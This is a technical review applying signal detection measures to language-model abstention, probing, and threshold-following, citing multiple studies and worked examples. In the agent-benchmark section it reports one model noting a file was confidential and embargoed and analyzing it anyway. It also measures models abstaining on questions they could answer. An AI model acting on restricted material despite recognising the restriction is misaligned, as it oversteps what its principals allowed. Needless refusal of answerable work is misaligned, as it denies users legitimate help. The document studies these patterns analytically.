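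Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But for GPT-4o, a statistical model using confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, which left most of the variation unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

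Every question had a correct option, despite the warning in the prompt. The experiment therefore studies doubt about an answer, which can differ from detecting that evidence is missing. DeepSeek-R1 could be quite confident that Kyle's book originally cost $26, because 25% is a plausible discount, while also detecting that the problem never states the discount. A two-stage account of missing evidence would need a first-stage signal that the evidence is insufficient, and these results don't show that models compare such a signal with a threshold.

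### Changing the confidence signal

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they calculated the margin by which the best answer was more probable than the abstention option. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they then averaged the activations for 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted the average for 25 questions with a small one.

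Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Subtracting the strongest version of this direction raised abstention to 66.5%, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0%, averaged over the middle layers studied.

An estimated 67% of steering's effect went through confidence, measured as the shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer. About 26% went through policy, meaning a change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. Steering also had a direct effect that neither measure captured. The three parts add up to more than the total effect because the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, so the shares are rough.

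The 67% figure is weak evidence for the two-stage account because this measure of confidence is nearly the same as the decision. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A shift in probability from abstaining to answering would account for much of any change in abstention, whatever caused it. The steering direction has a similar problem because it came from the margin between answering and abstaining.

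Adding the same vector on every question may only have moved the threshold for abstaining, as with Lavi and colleagues' direction. The accuracy figures fit this reading. Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions when steered most strongly toward abstaining and 93% when steered most strongly toward answering, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Many of the extra abstentions were therefore on questions it would have answered correctly.

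### Telling models which threshold to use

In the last phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Kumaran and colleagues summarized each model's behavior by the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time:

T₅₀ = scale × C + shift

This leaves out a small adjustment for question difficulty. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch from answering to abstaining when the instructed threshold passed 80%.

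| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Implied threshold in phase 2 | Scale | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% |

All four models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, and all were too cautious at 80% confidence. GPT-4o was the most cautious. Even if told to answer whenever it was more than 10% confident, it would abstain half the time when it was 60% confident.

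Gemma's figures depend on an unusual choice of prompt. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the models' policy and left their confidence largely unchanged. But they measured that confidence in the first phase, before the models had seen any threshold, so the instruction could not have affected it. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence again under the instruction, it shifted with the threshold. They interpret this later measure as a product of the decision, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot cleanly separate changes in confidence from changes in policy.

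### Two partial readouts of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate pass, how likely its earlier answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the confidence computed from the logits. The two measures correlated weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for the other.

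To find out where logit confidence and verbal confidence come from, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The probes explained 58% of the variance in logit confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence. They predicted each measure much better than the other measure did, and adding the other measure did not noticeably improve their predictions. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. The activations had to contain the logit confidence, because the model computes it from them. The result for verbal confidence is more informative because the model reported it later, in a separate pass.

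A probe trained to predict whether Gemma's answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for logit confidence. But Gemma's activations predicted later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures. Something in Gemma's internal state besides what those measures capture influences abstention, but nobody yet knows what it is.

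### Comparing models

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity and criterion in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in the original version of each task and abstain in the other, which contains a single change such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the instructions or a tool that fails. Refusing or asking for clarification counts as a hit in the changed version and a false alarm in the original. A positive criterion therefore means reluctance to abstain, as above.

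| Provider | Average c | Lowest and highest c | Average d′ | Lowest and highest d′ | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.70 | 0.56, 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.49, 2.06 | 2 |
| Open-weight developers | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.27, 1.44 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 0.25 | 0.04, 0.54 | 1.32 | 0.99, 1.78 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.01, 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.46, 1.73 | 3 |

The Google models were the most inclined to act, although there were only two. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.78 and 1.73), but their criteria were 0.47 and 0.01. The criterion can also change between generations of a model while sensitivity stays about the same. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, sensitivity rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. An ordinary abstention score would make the newer model look worse at recognizing when to stop.

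Some of these differences come from the scoring, which did not count an agent as abstaining if it stopped without explaining why. Kimi K2.5 stopped without explanation on 37.6% of the tasks where it should have abstained, so its criterion of 0.53 overstates how readily it acts. Each d′ also averages over eight kinds of problem, only some of which involve missing information.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also examined tasks where the agent could discover the problem only by using a tool. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the problem had appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. They describe this as a failure of compliance rather than awareness, but a problem's appearance in the output doesn't show that the model recognized it. In one task, location records placed a pedestrian about 7 kilometers away within ten minutes, and none of the tested models challenged this, so their responses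 don't show whether they noticed. GPT-5.4 did show that it recognized the problem in another task, where it wrote that a file was confidential and embargoed, then analyzed it anyway.

Dong and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by giving every question a known amount of evidence. Their test, FlipAct, describes an object in some condition and asks whether using a particular tool would be wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. A rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the object to its normal condition, from −3 to 3, and the right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. They then fit a curve to each model's answers:

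P(yes) = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))]

ΔU is the evidence score. The slope a measures sensitivity, because a steep curve means the answers depend strongly on the evidence. The crossing point τ, where the model would say yes (that is, act) half the time, measures the criterion, and a positive τ means a bias against acting. τ is almost exactly proportional to c/d′, the relative criterion that the meta-d′ fit holds constant. It therefore moves toward zero when sensitivity improves, even if c stays the same.

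Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. With reasoning turned off, 21 had a well-determined crossing point, and 18 of those were biased against acting. Larger models in the same family usually had steeper slopes, but size did not determine the crossing point. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which have the same number of parameters, had crossing points of 2.18 and −1.10.

These values are best used to see which side of zero a model is on and how models rank, because the smooth curve fits the answers imperfectly. Models responded to whether the evidence was negative but hardly to how strong it was, so the real pattern looks more like a step. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of yes answers never reached 50% at any evidence score, so their crossing points are extrapolated.

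Some of the models' apparent bias against using the tool was a bias toward the word "No". Dong and colleagues tested this by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant using it. Four of the 16 models had a threshold near zero and a strong bias toward "No", while the other 12 were still biased against using the tool. Studies of abstention could use the same check, since a model may be biased toward or against the words "I don't know" regardless of the evidence.

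Dong and colleagues also used training to move the criterion. They steered a model toward acting and trained an unsteered copy to match the steered model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from 2.33 to −2.11, while the slope rose only from 0.47 to 0.55. All four models trained this way became more likely to act, with no significant change in slope, though the researchers could not rule out a meaningful change in two of them. Accuracy rose by one to five points because all four models had initially acted too rarely. Training Qwen3-8B on the correct answers instead raised its slope to 1.09 and brought the crossing point close to zero.

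A criterion measured on one test may not apply to another. Models' crossing points on FlipAct did not correlate with their criteria on When2Call, which tests decisions about whether to call a tool. But when distillation made a model more likely to act on FlipAct, it also made the model more likely to act on all six other benchmarks.

### How wording moves the threshold

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to make agents more careful with a stronger instruction, which told them to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask for clarification if it was not. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.7's criterion fell from 0.01 to −0.65, while its d′ hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77). It wrongly abstained on 40.7% of the intact tasks, up from 18.8%, and handled both versions correctly in 51.2% of pairs, down from 59.1%.

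The same instruction helped Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been much too ready to act. Their d′ also rose, from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek. The researchers knew which problems the benchmark contained when they wrote the instruction, so it may have worked partly as a checklist, like the lists of facts that helped Fox and colleagues' checkers find omissions.

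Offering a way to abstain can itself have a large effect on a model's answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether conclusions were true or false given some premises. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

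When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the abstentions were largely an artifact of the prompt. But guessing would get 50% right, so models that could work out only about a third of these questions and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. The abstentions were also selective, since the models got about 91% right on the questions they still answered, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything.

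The extra option also changes the problem. A model with two options can infer that a conclusion it can't prove is probably false, but with a third it must consider that the premises may not settle the matter, which is a legitimate answer in both datasets. The models may simply have needed stronger proof before answering true or false. Such a change of threshold could partly explain why multiple-choice questions were less affected.

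Instructions about scoring should control the threshold more precisely. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only when p exceeds t. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this rule on 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training.

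The models barely followed the threshold t. With t at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. Abstention had little room to rise from 91%, but it also fell without the line, by 5.5 points. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, which left plenty of room for an increase, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

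Individual decisions were also inconsistent: without the added line, some versions declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40.1% in the worst case. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its probability of being right with each threshold could not produce that pattern.

Models often fail to follow the threshold even when the prompt gives the probability that an answer is correct, so the failure can't be due only to not knowing how likely they are to be right. Moon told models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.18, when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question.

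Larger models respond to stated thresholds, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but imperfectly. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. Moon's own tests included no model above 32 billion parameters.

Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, used the model's own judgment of each answer to estimate the probability that it was right, and withheld answers whose probability was below t. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it scored clearly better than the models' own decisions with the added line. But it needed labeled questions to calibrate the probabilities. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions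 and applied it to another, it scored worse at 0.75 than abstaining on every question would have.

### What a guessing rate leaves out

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that, on its AA-Omniscience test, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same test (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

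These rates don't establish that Gemini 4 Argon is better at recognizing what it doesn't know, because a model that abstained on every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. To separate sensitivity from the threshold, we would also need to know how often each model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this calculation because their models answered the same questions with and without the option to abstain. If each model would have given the same answer in both phases, which is approximately true, a hit is an abstention on a question the model would have got wrong, and a false alarm is an abstention on one it would have got right. The calculation excludes Gemma because the paper's figures for its wrong answers and abstentions are inconsistent.

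| Model | Guessing rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 63% | 53% | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 5% | 87% | 80% | 0.30 | −0.98 |
| Qwen 80B | 27% | 53% | 39% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek's guessing rate is almost as low as Gemini 4 Argon's, but it achieved this by abstaining on 80% of the questions it could answer. The three models had about the same sensitivity, and most of the difference in their guessing rates came from the criterion. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could also come from the criterion, or Gemini 4 Argon could be more sensitive. Making both models answer every question in a second run would help show which explanation is right.

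The three models' confidence in the first phase predicted their errors better than their abstentions did. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.7 to 0.9, while the abstentions had a d′ of 0.26 to 0.35. Some of this difference may arise because the models changed their answers between phases. If the rest is real, the decision to abstain also depended on something other than the chance of being wrong, so moving the threshold would not be enough to remove it.

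## Whether meta-d′ can measure the gap

Meta-d′ does not measure the gap between a model's internal detection and its answers. The M-ratio compares a model's confidence with its own decisions, so it is unaffected by information that never reached those decisions. A model could lose half its internal sensitivity on the way to its answers and still have an M-ratio of 1, the value for an ideal observer. A more direct measure is the d′ of the model's abstentions divided by the d′ of a probe, reported together with the criterion. This ratio also has problems, and on published data it differs greatly between kinds of unanswerable question.

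### Four ways to set up the measurement

Before applying any of these measures, a researcher has to choose what counts as the model's decision and what counts as its confidence.

| Decision | Confidence | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining or answering | None | Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) of the output |
| An answer given when abstaining is not allowed | Abstaining or answering in a second pass | How well abstentions track the model's own errors |
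| "Sufficient" or "insufficient" | A rating of that judgment | Share of the judgment's sensitivity that appears in the rating (M-ratio) |
| Abstaining or answering, compared with a probe | None | Share of the probe's sensitivity that reaches the output |

Treating an abstention as a report of missing evidence is the simplest choice, but it gives no meta-d′ because the model has not rated its confidence in the decision. Using the sign of the logit margin as the decision and its size as the confidence would fill that gap, but taking both from one number forces the M-ratio toward 1, as it did with open-ended answers. The M-ratios that Cacioli first obtained from such answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative widths of the models' two evidence curves, so they reflected the shape of the curves rather than insight.

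Researchers could also make the model answer every question, then repeat the questions with abstaining allowed and treat an abstention as low confidence. This works for measuring doubt about an answer, but not for measuring detection of missing evidence. Fitting meta-d′ requires every item to be one of two types, such as true and false statements, and a question with no right answer is neither. Researchers can still calculate how often the model keeps its right and wrong answers when it may abstain. But if it gets every sufficient question right, its right answers are all on sufficient items and its wrong ones all on insufficient items, so the type-2 table is just the type-1 table with new labels. Model A, from the first example, abstained on 70% of insufficient items and 10% of sufficient ones. It would keep 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d′ of 1.81,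 the same as its type-1 d′. If the model also gets some sufficient questions wrong, the result mixes the effects of missing evidence and ordinary ignorance.

Yes-or-no confidence may also measure response style as much as self-monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test, which asks models to keep or withdraw each answer.

Of the four designs, only the one that asks a model to judge the evidence "sufficient" or "insufficient" and then rate its confidence meets the requirements of meta-d′. The deleted "the" task had this form. But the result describes what a model reports when asked about the evidence, and the same model may answer an incomplete question without expressing doubt if it isn't asked.

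The remaining design compares two type-1 sensitivities, one from the activations and one from the output. Villuri and colleagues made this comparison for logical validity. In Qwen3-0.6B, d′ was 2.28 along the probe's direction and 1.72, or 75% as much, along the direction the model uses to choose between YES and NO. In the 4B model, both were 3.74.

### Noise that enters before the decision

An invented model, E, shows why the M-ratio can miss the gap. Its internal evidence that something is missing has a mean of −1 on sufficient questions and 1 on insufficient ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, so its internal d′ is 2. On the way to the output, the evidence picks up independent noise with a variance of 3. Variances add, so the evidence that reaches the output has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The means are still 2 apart, which gives

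output d′ = 2/2 = 1

E bases both its decision and its confidence on this noisy copy. With the threshold at the midpoint, it judges 69% of questions correctly. It would judge 84% correctly if it used its internal evidence directly.

The evidence that reaches E's output is just like the evidence of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, and E uses it in the same way, so the two would produce the same confidence ratings. E's meta-d′ is therefore 1, and its M-ratio is 1/1 = 1. If the noise has variance v, d′ and meta-d′ are both 2/√(1 + v), so the M-ratio would stay at 1 even as more noise brought E's answers close to chance.

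Model D, from the earlier worked example, has a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.5. If its internal d′ is also 2, D and E have equally informative internal evidence and the same meta-d′. E has twice D's M-ratio, even though D makes much better decisions.

Dayan derives the general rule that meta-d′ equals d′ if the confidence judgment has exactly the same information as the decision. Servajean and Servajean interpret an M-ratio of 1 as meaning that the model has used all the available information. That is correct if "available" means available to the decision, but the M-ratio does not measure what information the activations contained.

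The word "readout" can be confusing here because *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) uses it for the step in which an observer reads its own evidence to form its confidence. Noise at that step lowers the M-ratio without changing the decision, as in model D. In model E, the noise comes earlier and affects both the decision and the confidence.

### Confidence that keeps what the decision lost

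The opposite can also happen. Model F has the same internal evidence as E and makes its decisions from the same noisy copy, so its output d′ is also 1. But F bases its confidence on the original evidence, giving high confidence when that evidence supports its decision by more than one unit and low confidence otherwise.

F gives high confidence to about 61% of its right decisions and 6% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 2.7 to match those rates, so F's meta-d′ and M-ratio are both about 2.7. The ratio correctly shows that F's confidence contains information its decisions lack. But meta-d′ is higher than the internal d′ of 2, so it isn't an estimate of the internal evidence either.

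The overshoot occurs because F's original evidence sometimes contradicts its decision, and F then rates that decision as probably wrong. An ideal observer always chooses the answer its evidence favors, so it never rates its decision as more likely wrong than right. The fit can reproduce F's low confidence in its errors only by raising meta-d′. One of Dayan's simulations shows the same effect with very little extra information. The decision had a d′ of 1, and the confidence judgment used a noisy copy of the decision's evidence and a separate clue with a d′ of 0.4. Together, all this information would have supported a d′ of about 1.08, but meta-d′ was 1.7.

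| Model | Where the noise enters | Internal d′ | Output d′ | meta-d′ | Output d′ / internal d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Between the decision and the confidence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | Before both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F | Before the decision only | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

E and F make equally good decisions and have the same internal–output gap, but their M-ratios are very different. D has no gap in its decisions and the lowest M-ratio of the three.

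M-ratios above 1 also occur in people. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* calls this superefficiency and notes that it is not well understood. An M-ratio can be close to 1 when noise lowers the quality of confidence but extra information raises it, so that the two effects cancel. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* estimates these effects separately. This method still compares confidence with decisions, so it would not detect the loss in model E.

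### A model that never abstains

If a model never abstains, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0. Because z(0) is negative infinity, d′ subtracts one infinity from another and is undefined. The M-ratio then has no denominator, and meta-d′ can't be fitted because the fit needs the relative criterion c/d′. Meta-d′ therefore can't be used on a model that answers every question, which is the most obvious case of a possible internal–output gap.

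A model's output may contain graded information even when it gives the same answer every time. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, so its answers had no measurable d′, but its logit margin had a d′ of 1.72. If the logits are unavailable, confidence ratings can be used instead. When a model always responds "sufficient", AUROC2 measures how well its confidence separates questions with sufficient evidence from those without, and the formula used for probes converts AUROC2 to a type-1 d′.

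A researcher can also move the threshold by changing the prompt. In a second series of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told models that one of the two possible responses carried a high risk. In all three tasks, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky response, and its criterion was above 0.6 or below −0.6 depending on which response was risky. The other two models mostly shifted away from the risky response too, though some shifts were too small to be significant. This method gives several points on the type-1 ROC without confidence ratings. But the prompt can also change sensitivity. In the deleted "the" task, GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the neutral prompt and one of the risk prompts, so the points from those prompts did not lie on a single curve.

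### A worked case: Llama 3.1 8B

A small study published as a forum post reports both quantities needed for a type-1 comparison. It tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SelfAware, which combines answerable questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA with questions that are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. Its probes read the activations at the last token of each question, and Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct judged whether each response was an abstention.

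| Question | Abstained | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 1,032 |
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 2,337 |

The hit rate is 252/1,032, or 24.4%, and the false-alarm rate is 641/2,337, or 27.4%. This gives

d′ = z(0.244) − z(0.274) = −0.693 + 0.600 = −0.09

c = −½ (−0.693 − 0.600) = 0.65

Llama's main problem was that it abstained no more often on the unanswerable questions than on the others. The sensitivity estimate is negative, but that may be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.01. The criterion also shows some reluctance to abstain, which is consistent with the low hit rate the post emphasizes. But lowering the threshold for abstaining would not have helped if the output really had no sensitivity.

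The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, averaged over the two kinds of question. If it was equally accurate on both, its d′ is 2 × z(0.974), or about 3.9. The post also gives scores along a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for each kind. The averages and spreads of these scores imply a d′ of about 2.9. By either measure, the activations separate the two kinds of question very well, but the output does not separate them at all.

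This gap is probably overstated, partly because the two sets of questions came from different sources, so a probe can learn to tell trivia from philosophical speculation without detecting that an answer is unavailable. Some of the post's results support this. Among the unanswerable questions, those that Llama answered scored as more unanswerable on average (−1.82) than those it declined (−1.47), where lower means more unanswerable. If the direction represented the evidence that leads Llama to abstain, the questions it declined should have scored as more unanswerable. The post suggests that the most extreme questions may be silly ones that invite a playful answer.

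Nguyen and colleagues provide a rough check. They applied detectors trained on other datasets to the same model's handling of SelfAware, so the detectors could not learn the difference between SelfAware's two sources. The paper's own policy was right on 76.4% of questions, and HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full activations, was right on 78.2%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as in the paper's main datasets, these accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 to 1.6. The detectors may also have lost accuracy because their thresholds did not suit the new questions. The transferable signal could therefore be stronger than these figures suggest, but its d′ is likely well below 3.9.

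The output d′ may also be too low because the model doesn't know some of the answers. SelfAware counts a trivia question as answerable whether or not an 8-billion-parameter model knows the answer, so some of the 641 false alarms were reasonable abstentions. The post doesn't give the number. Removing those questions would raise the output d′ to 0.3 if they made up half of the false alarms, and to 1.1 if they made up nine in ten. The model's ignorance could therefore hide a moderate sensitivity only if it explained nearly all the false alarms.

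The labels may also be wrong. In the post, the 3-billion-parameter judge's labels matched a human reading of all 15 responses checked, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. Random errors would shrink the difference between the two abstention rates without reversing it. Systematic errors could distort the results more. For example, a model might typically reply to a subjective question by saying that opinions differ and then surveying them. Counting such replies as answers would lower the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate.

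The same model did better in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. On KUQ, whose unanswerable questions resemble SelfAware's, its margin favored abstaining on 65.4% of unanswerable questions and 28.6% of answerable ones, for a d′ of 0.96. On SelfAware itself, the margin had the right sign for 65.5% of questions, which implies a d′ of at least 0.8 if half the questions were unanswerable. These results may conflict with the forum post's because the studies used different prompts or recognized abstentions differently. An output d′ near zero does not seem to be a fixed property of the model.

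### The commit–abstain results as d′

Converting the average results from the commit–abstain study gives a smaller gap.

| What separates the questions | Source of the estimate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice to answer or abstain | Hit rate 70.4%, false-alarm rate 32.0% | 1.00 |
| Logit margin | AUROC 0.782 | 1.10 |
| Policy trained on the circuit | AUROC 0.864 | 1.55 |
| Policy trained on the circuit | Hit rate 75.5%, false-alarm rate 12.7% | 1.83 |

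The model's choice is the sign of its margin, so the two should have nearly the same d′ if the two bell curves are equally wide, because a threshold doesn't change d′ in that case. The policy has two d′ estimates because the real curves don't fit that assumption and the figures are averages. It is best to compare estimates calculated the same way. The margin has 71% of the policy's sensitivity when both are calculated from the areas, and the model's choice has 55% when both are calculated from the rates.

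Both percentages are rough because they were calculated from rates averaged over ten models and three datasets before conversion to d′. Averaging rates from settings with different thresholds usually lowers d′. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had a much lower threshold for abstaining on MuSiQue than on KUQ, and its MuSiQue hit rate was 98.4% with a false-alarm rate of 74.0%. Its d′ is 0.93 when calculated from rates averaged over the three datasets, while the average of its three separate d′ values is 1.17.

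The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Nguyen and colleagues give enough detail to calculate d′ for each model on each dataset. The table shows the average d′ over the ten models for each dataset.

| Dataset | Why the questions are unanswerable | Model's choice, d′ | Trained policy, d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 1.17 | 2.91 | 0.40 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage does not contain the answer | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
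| MuSiQue | A supporting paragraph is missing | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.90 |

The gap is largest on KUQ, where the questions come without a text, and nearly disappears on MuSiQue, the clearest test of missing evidence. On MuSiQue, the models abstained on 88% of unanswerable questions and 47% of answerable ones, compared with 74% and 19% for the policy. The policy was more accurate (77% versus 70%), but most of that gain came from a better threshold. At a d′ of 1.38, an unbiased threshold alone would have raised the models' accuracy to about 75%.

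The policy receives only the contributions of selected components, so the full activations could contain more information. HaMI had access to the full activations but did no better on MuSiQue, where its accuracy averaged 75%. Two quite different detectors therefore found little that the models' own choices had missed, though this doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing more.

The large gap on KUQ may be partly due to wording, as in the forum study. The policy was right on 92% of KUQ questions, which resembled its training questions, but on only 76% of SelfAware questions for the same ten models. Some of what it learned from KUQ was probably specific to that dataset.

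### Choosing a measure

The ratio of output d′ to probe d′ is the best of these measures for the internal–output gap because it compares the two stages directly. It would be 0.5 for models E and F and 1 for model D. Also reporting the criterion shows whether a poor hit rate comes from lost information or from a high threshold for abstaining.

The ratio's main weakness is its denominator, which comes from a probe. A probe that has learned to recognize a dataset's wording makes the gap look too large, and one that misses part of the signal makes it look too small. The ratio can even exceed 1 if the output uses information the probe missed. The ratio also depends on how the researcher estimates d′. Villuri and colleagues' direct measurements gave 75% for Qwen3-0.6B and 100% for the 4B model, but converting their areas under the ROC curve gives about 67% and 89%. A probe also requires access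 to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models.

The M-ratio needs only decisions and ratings, so anyone can measure it in a model available through an ordinary interface. It is the right choice when a person or program will use the model's confidence to decide which of its judgments to check, and the question is whether that confidence reflects everything behind the judgments. Rahnev found no measure that was clearly better for this purpose. Ideally, researchers would report both ratios, because they locate different losses:

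meta-d′ / internal d′ = (output d′ / internal d′) × (meta-d′ / output d′)

The last term is the M-ratio. The product is 0.5 for both D and E, and the separate terms show where each model lost its sensitivity. For F the product is about 1.35, which is greater than 1, so the product is not always a share of the internal evidence.

Meta-I measures the information that confidence carries about correctness, and it is useful when the assumptions behind d′ fail. It also works for a model that never abstains. For such a model, it equals the information that confidence carries about whether the evidence is missing.

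However, meta-I cannot identify the gap without an internal measurement. Meta-I1r divides meta-I by its value for an ideal observer with the same output d′. If E reported its confidence on a continuous scale, this ratio would be 1, so it would not show the loss, for the same reason as the M-ratio. Meta-I2r, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, would be 6% for E and 19% for an observer that used all of E's internal evidence. But it would also be 6% for a model that had an internal d′ of only 1 and lost none of it.

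A researcher could instead compare how much information the activations and the output carry about the question's type. This doesn't assume bell curves, but the result depends on the threshold as well as on sensitivity. With a d′ of 2 and the best threshold, a model's choice between abstaining and answering carries 0.37 bits about whether evidence is missing, while E's choice carries 0.11 bits. If a model with the same d′ of 2 has a threshold so high that it never abstains, its choice carries 0 bits, although correcting the threshold would raise this to 0.37 bits.

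## Statistical limits with language models

Psychologists developed d′ and meta-d′ to study people who judge nearly the same stimulus hundreds of times. A language model usually answers many different questions once each, which changes what these measures mean and how far the estimates can be off.

### Differences between questions replace noise

When a person judges the same faint patch twice, the evidence differs because perception is noisy. The width of the two bell curves behind d′ comes largely from this noise. A language model under greedy decoding always writes the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces essentially the same logit margin and the same answer every time. The width of the curves then comes only from differences between questions, so d′ describes a model together with a particular set of questions.

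Suppose a model, G, registers exactly 1 more unit of evidence whenever a question loses a fact it needs. If the evidence varies across complete questions with a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 1. If a more varied set of questions doubles that standard deviation, d′ falls to 0.5, even though G still registers 1 more unit for the incomplete version in every matched pair. But G is given only one version of each question and has one threshold for all of them. With the best threshold, it would be right 69% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Because d′ measures how well a single threshold could use the evidence, it can be low even when comparing the versions within each pair shows that the model registers the missing fact.

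The two kinds of comparison can also disagree in real data. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on early reasoning predicted whether an answer would be right. On 1,164 further questions, the model's token probabilities and some simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well, so the probe may partly have been detecting how hard the question was. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

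Sampling words at random, instead of greedily, brings back some noise between trials. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from differences between questions:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Two models could each abstain on half of their trials, one always on the same questions and the other at random. Their total variance is the same, but it lies entirely between questions for the first model and entirely within questions for the second. Asking each question several times tells them apart. With N questions and K replies to each, the standard error of the abstention rate is

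√[(between + within/K) / N]

Repeats therefore shrink only the second part. Asking a greedy model 100 questions ten times each yields 100 observations, not 1,000.

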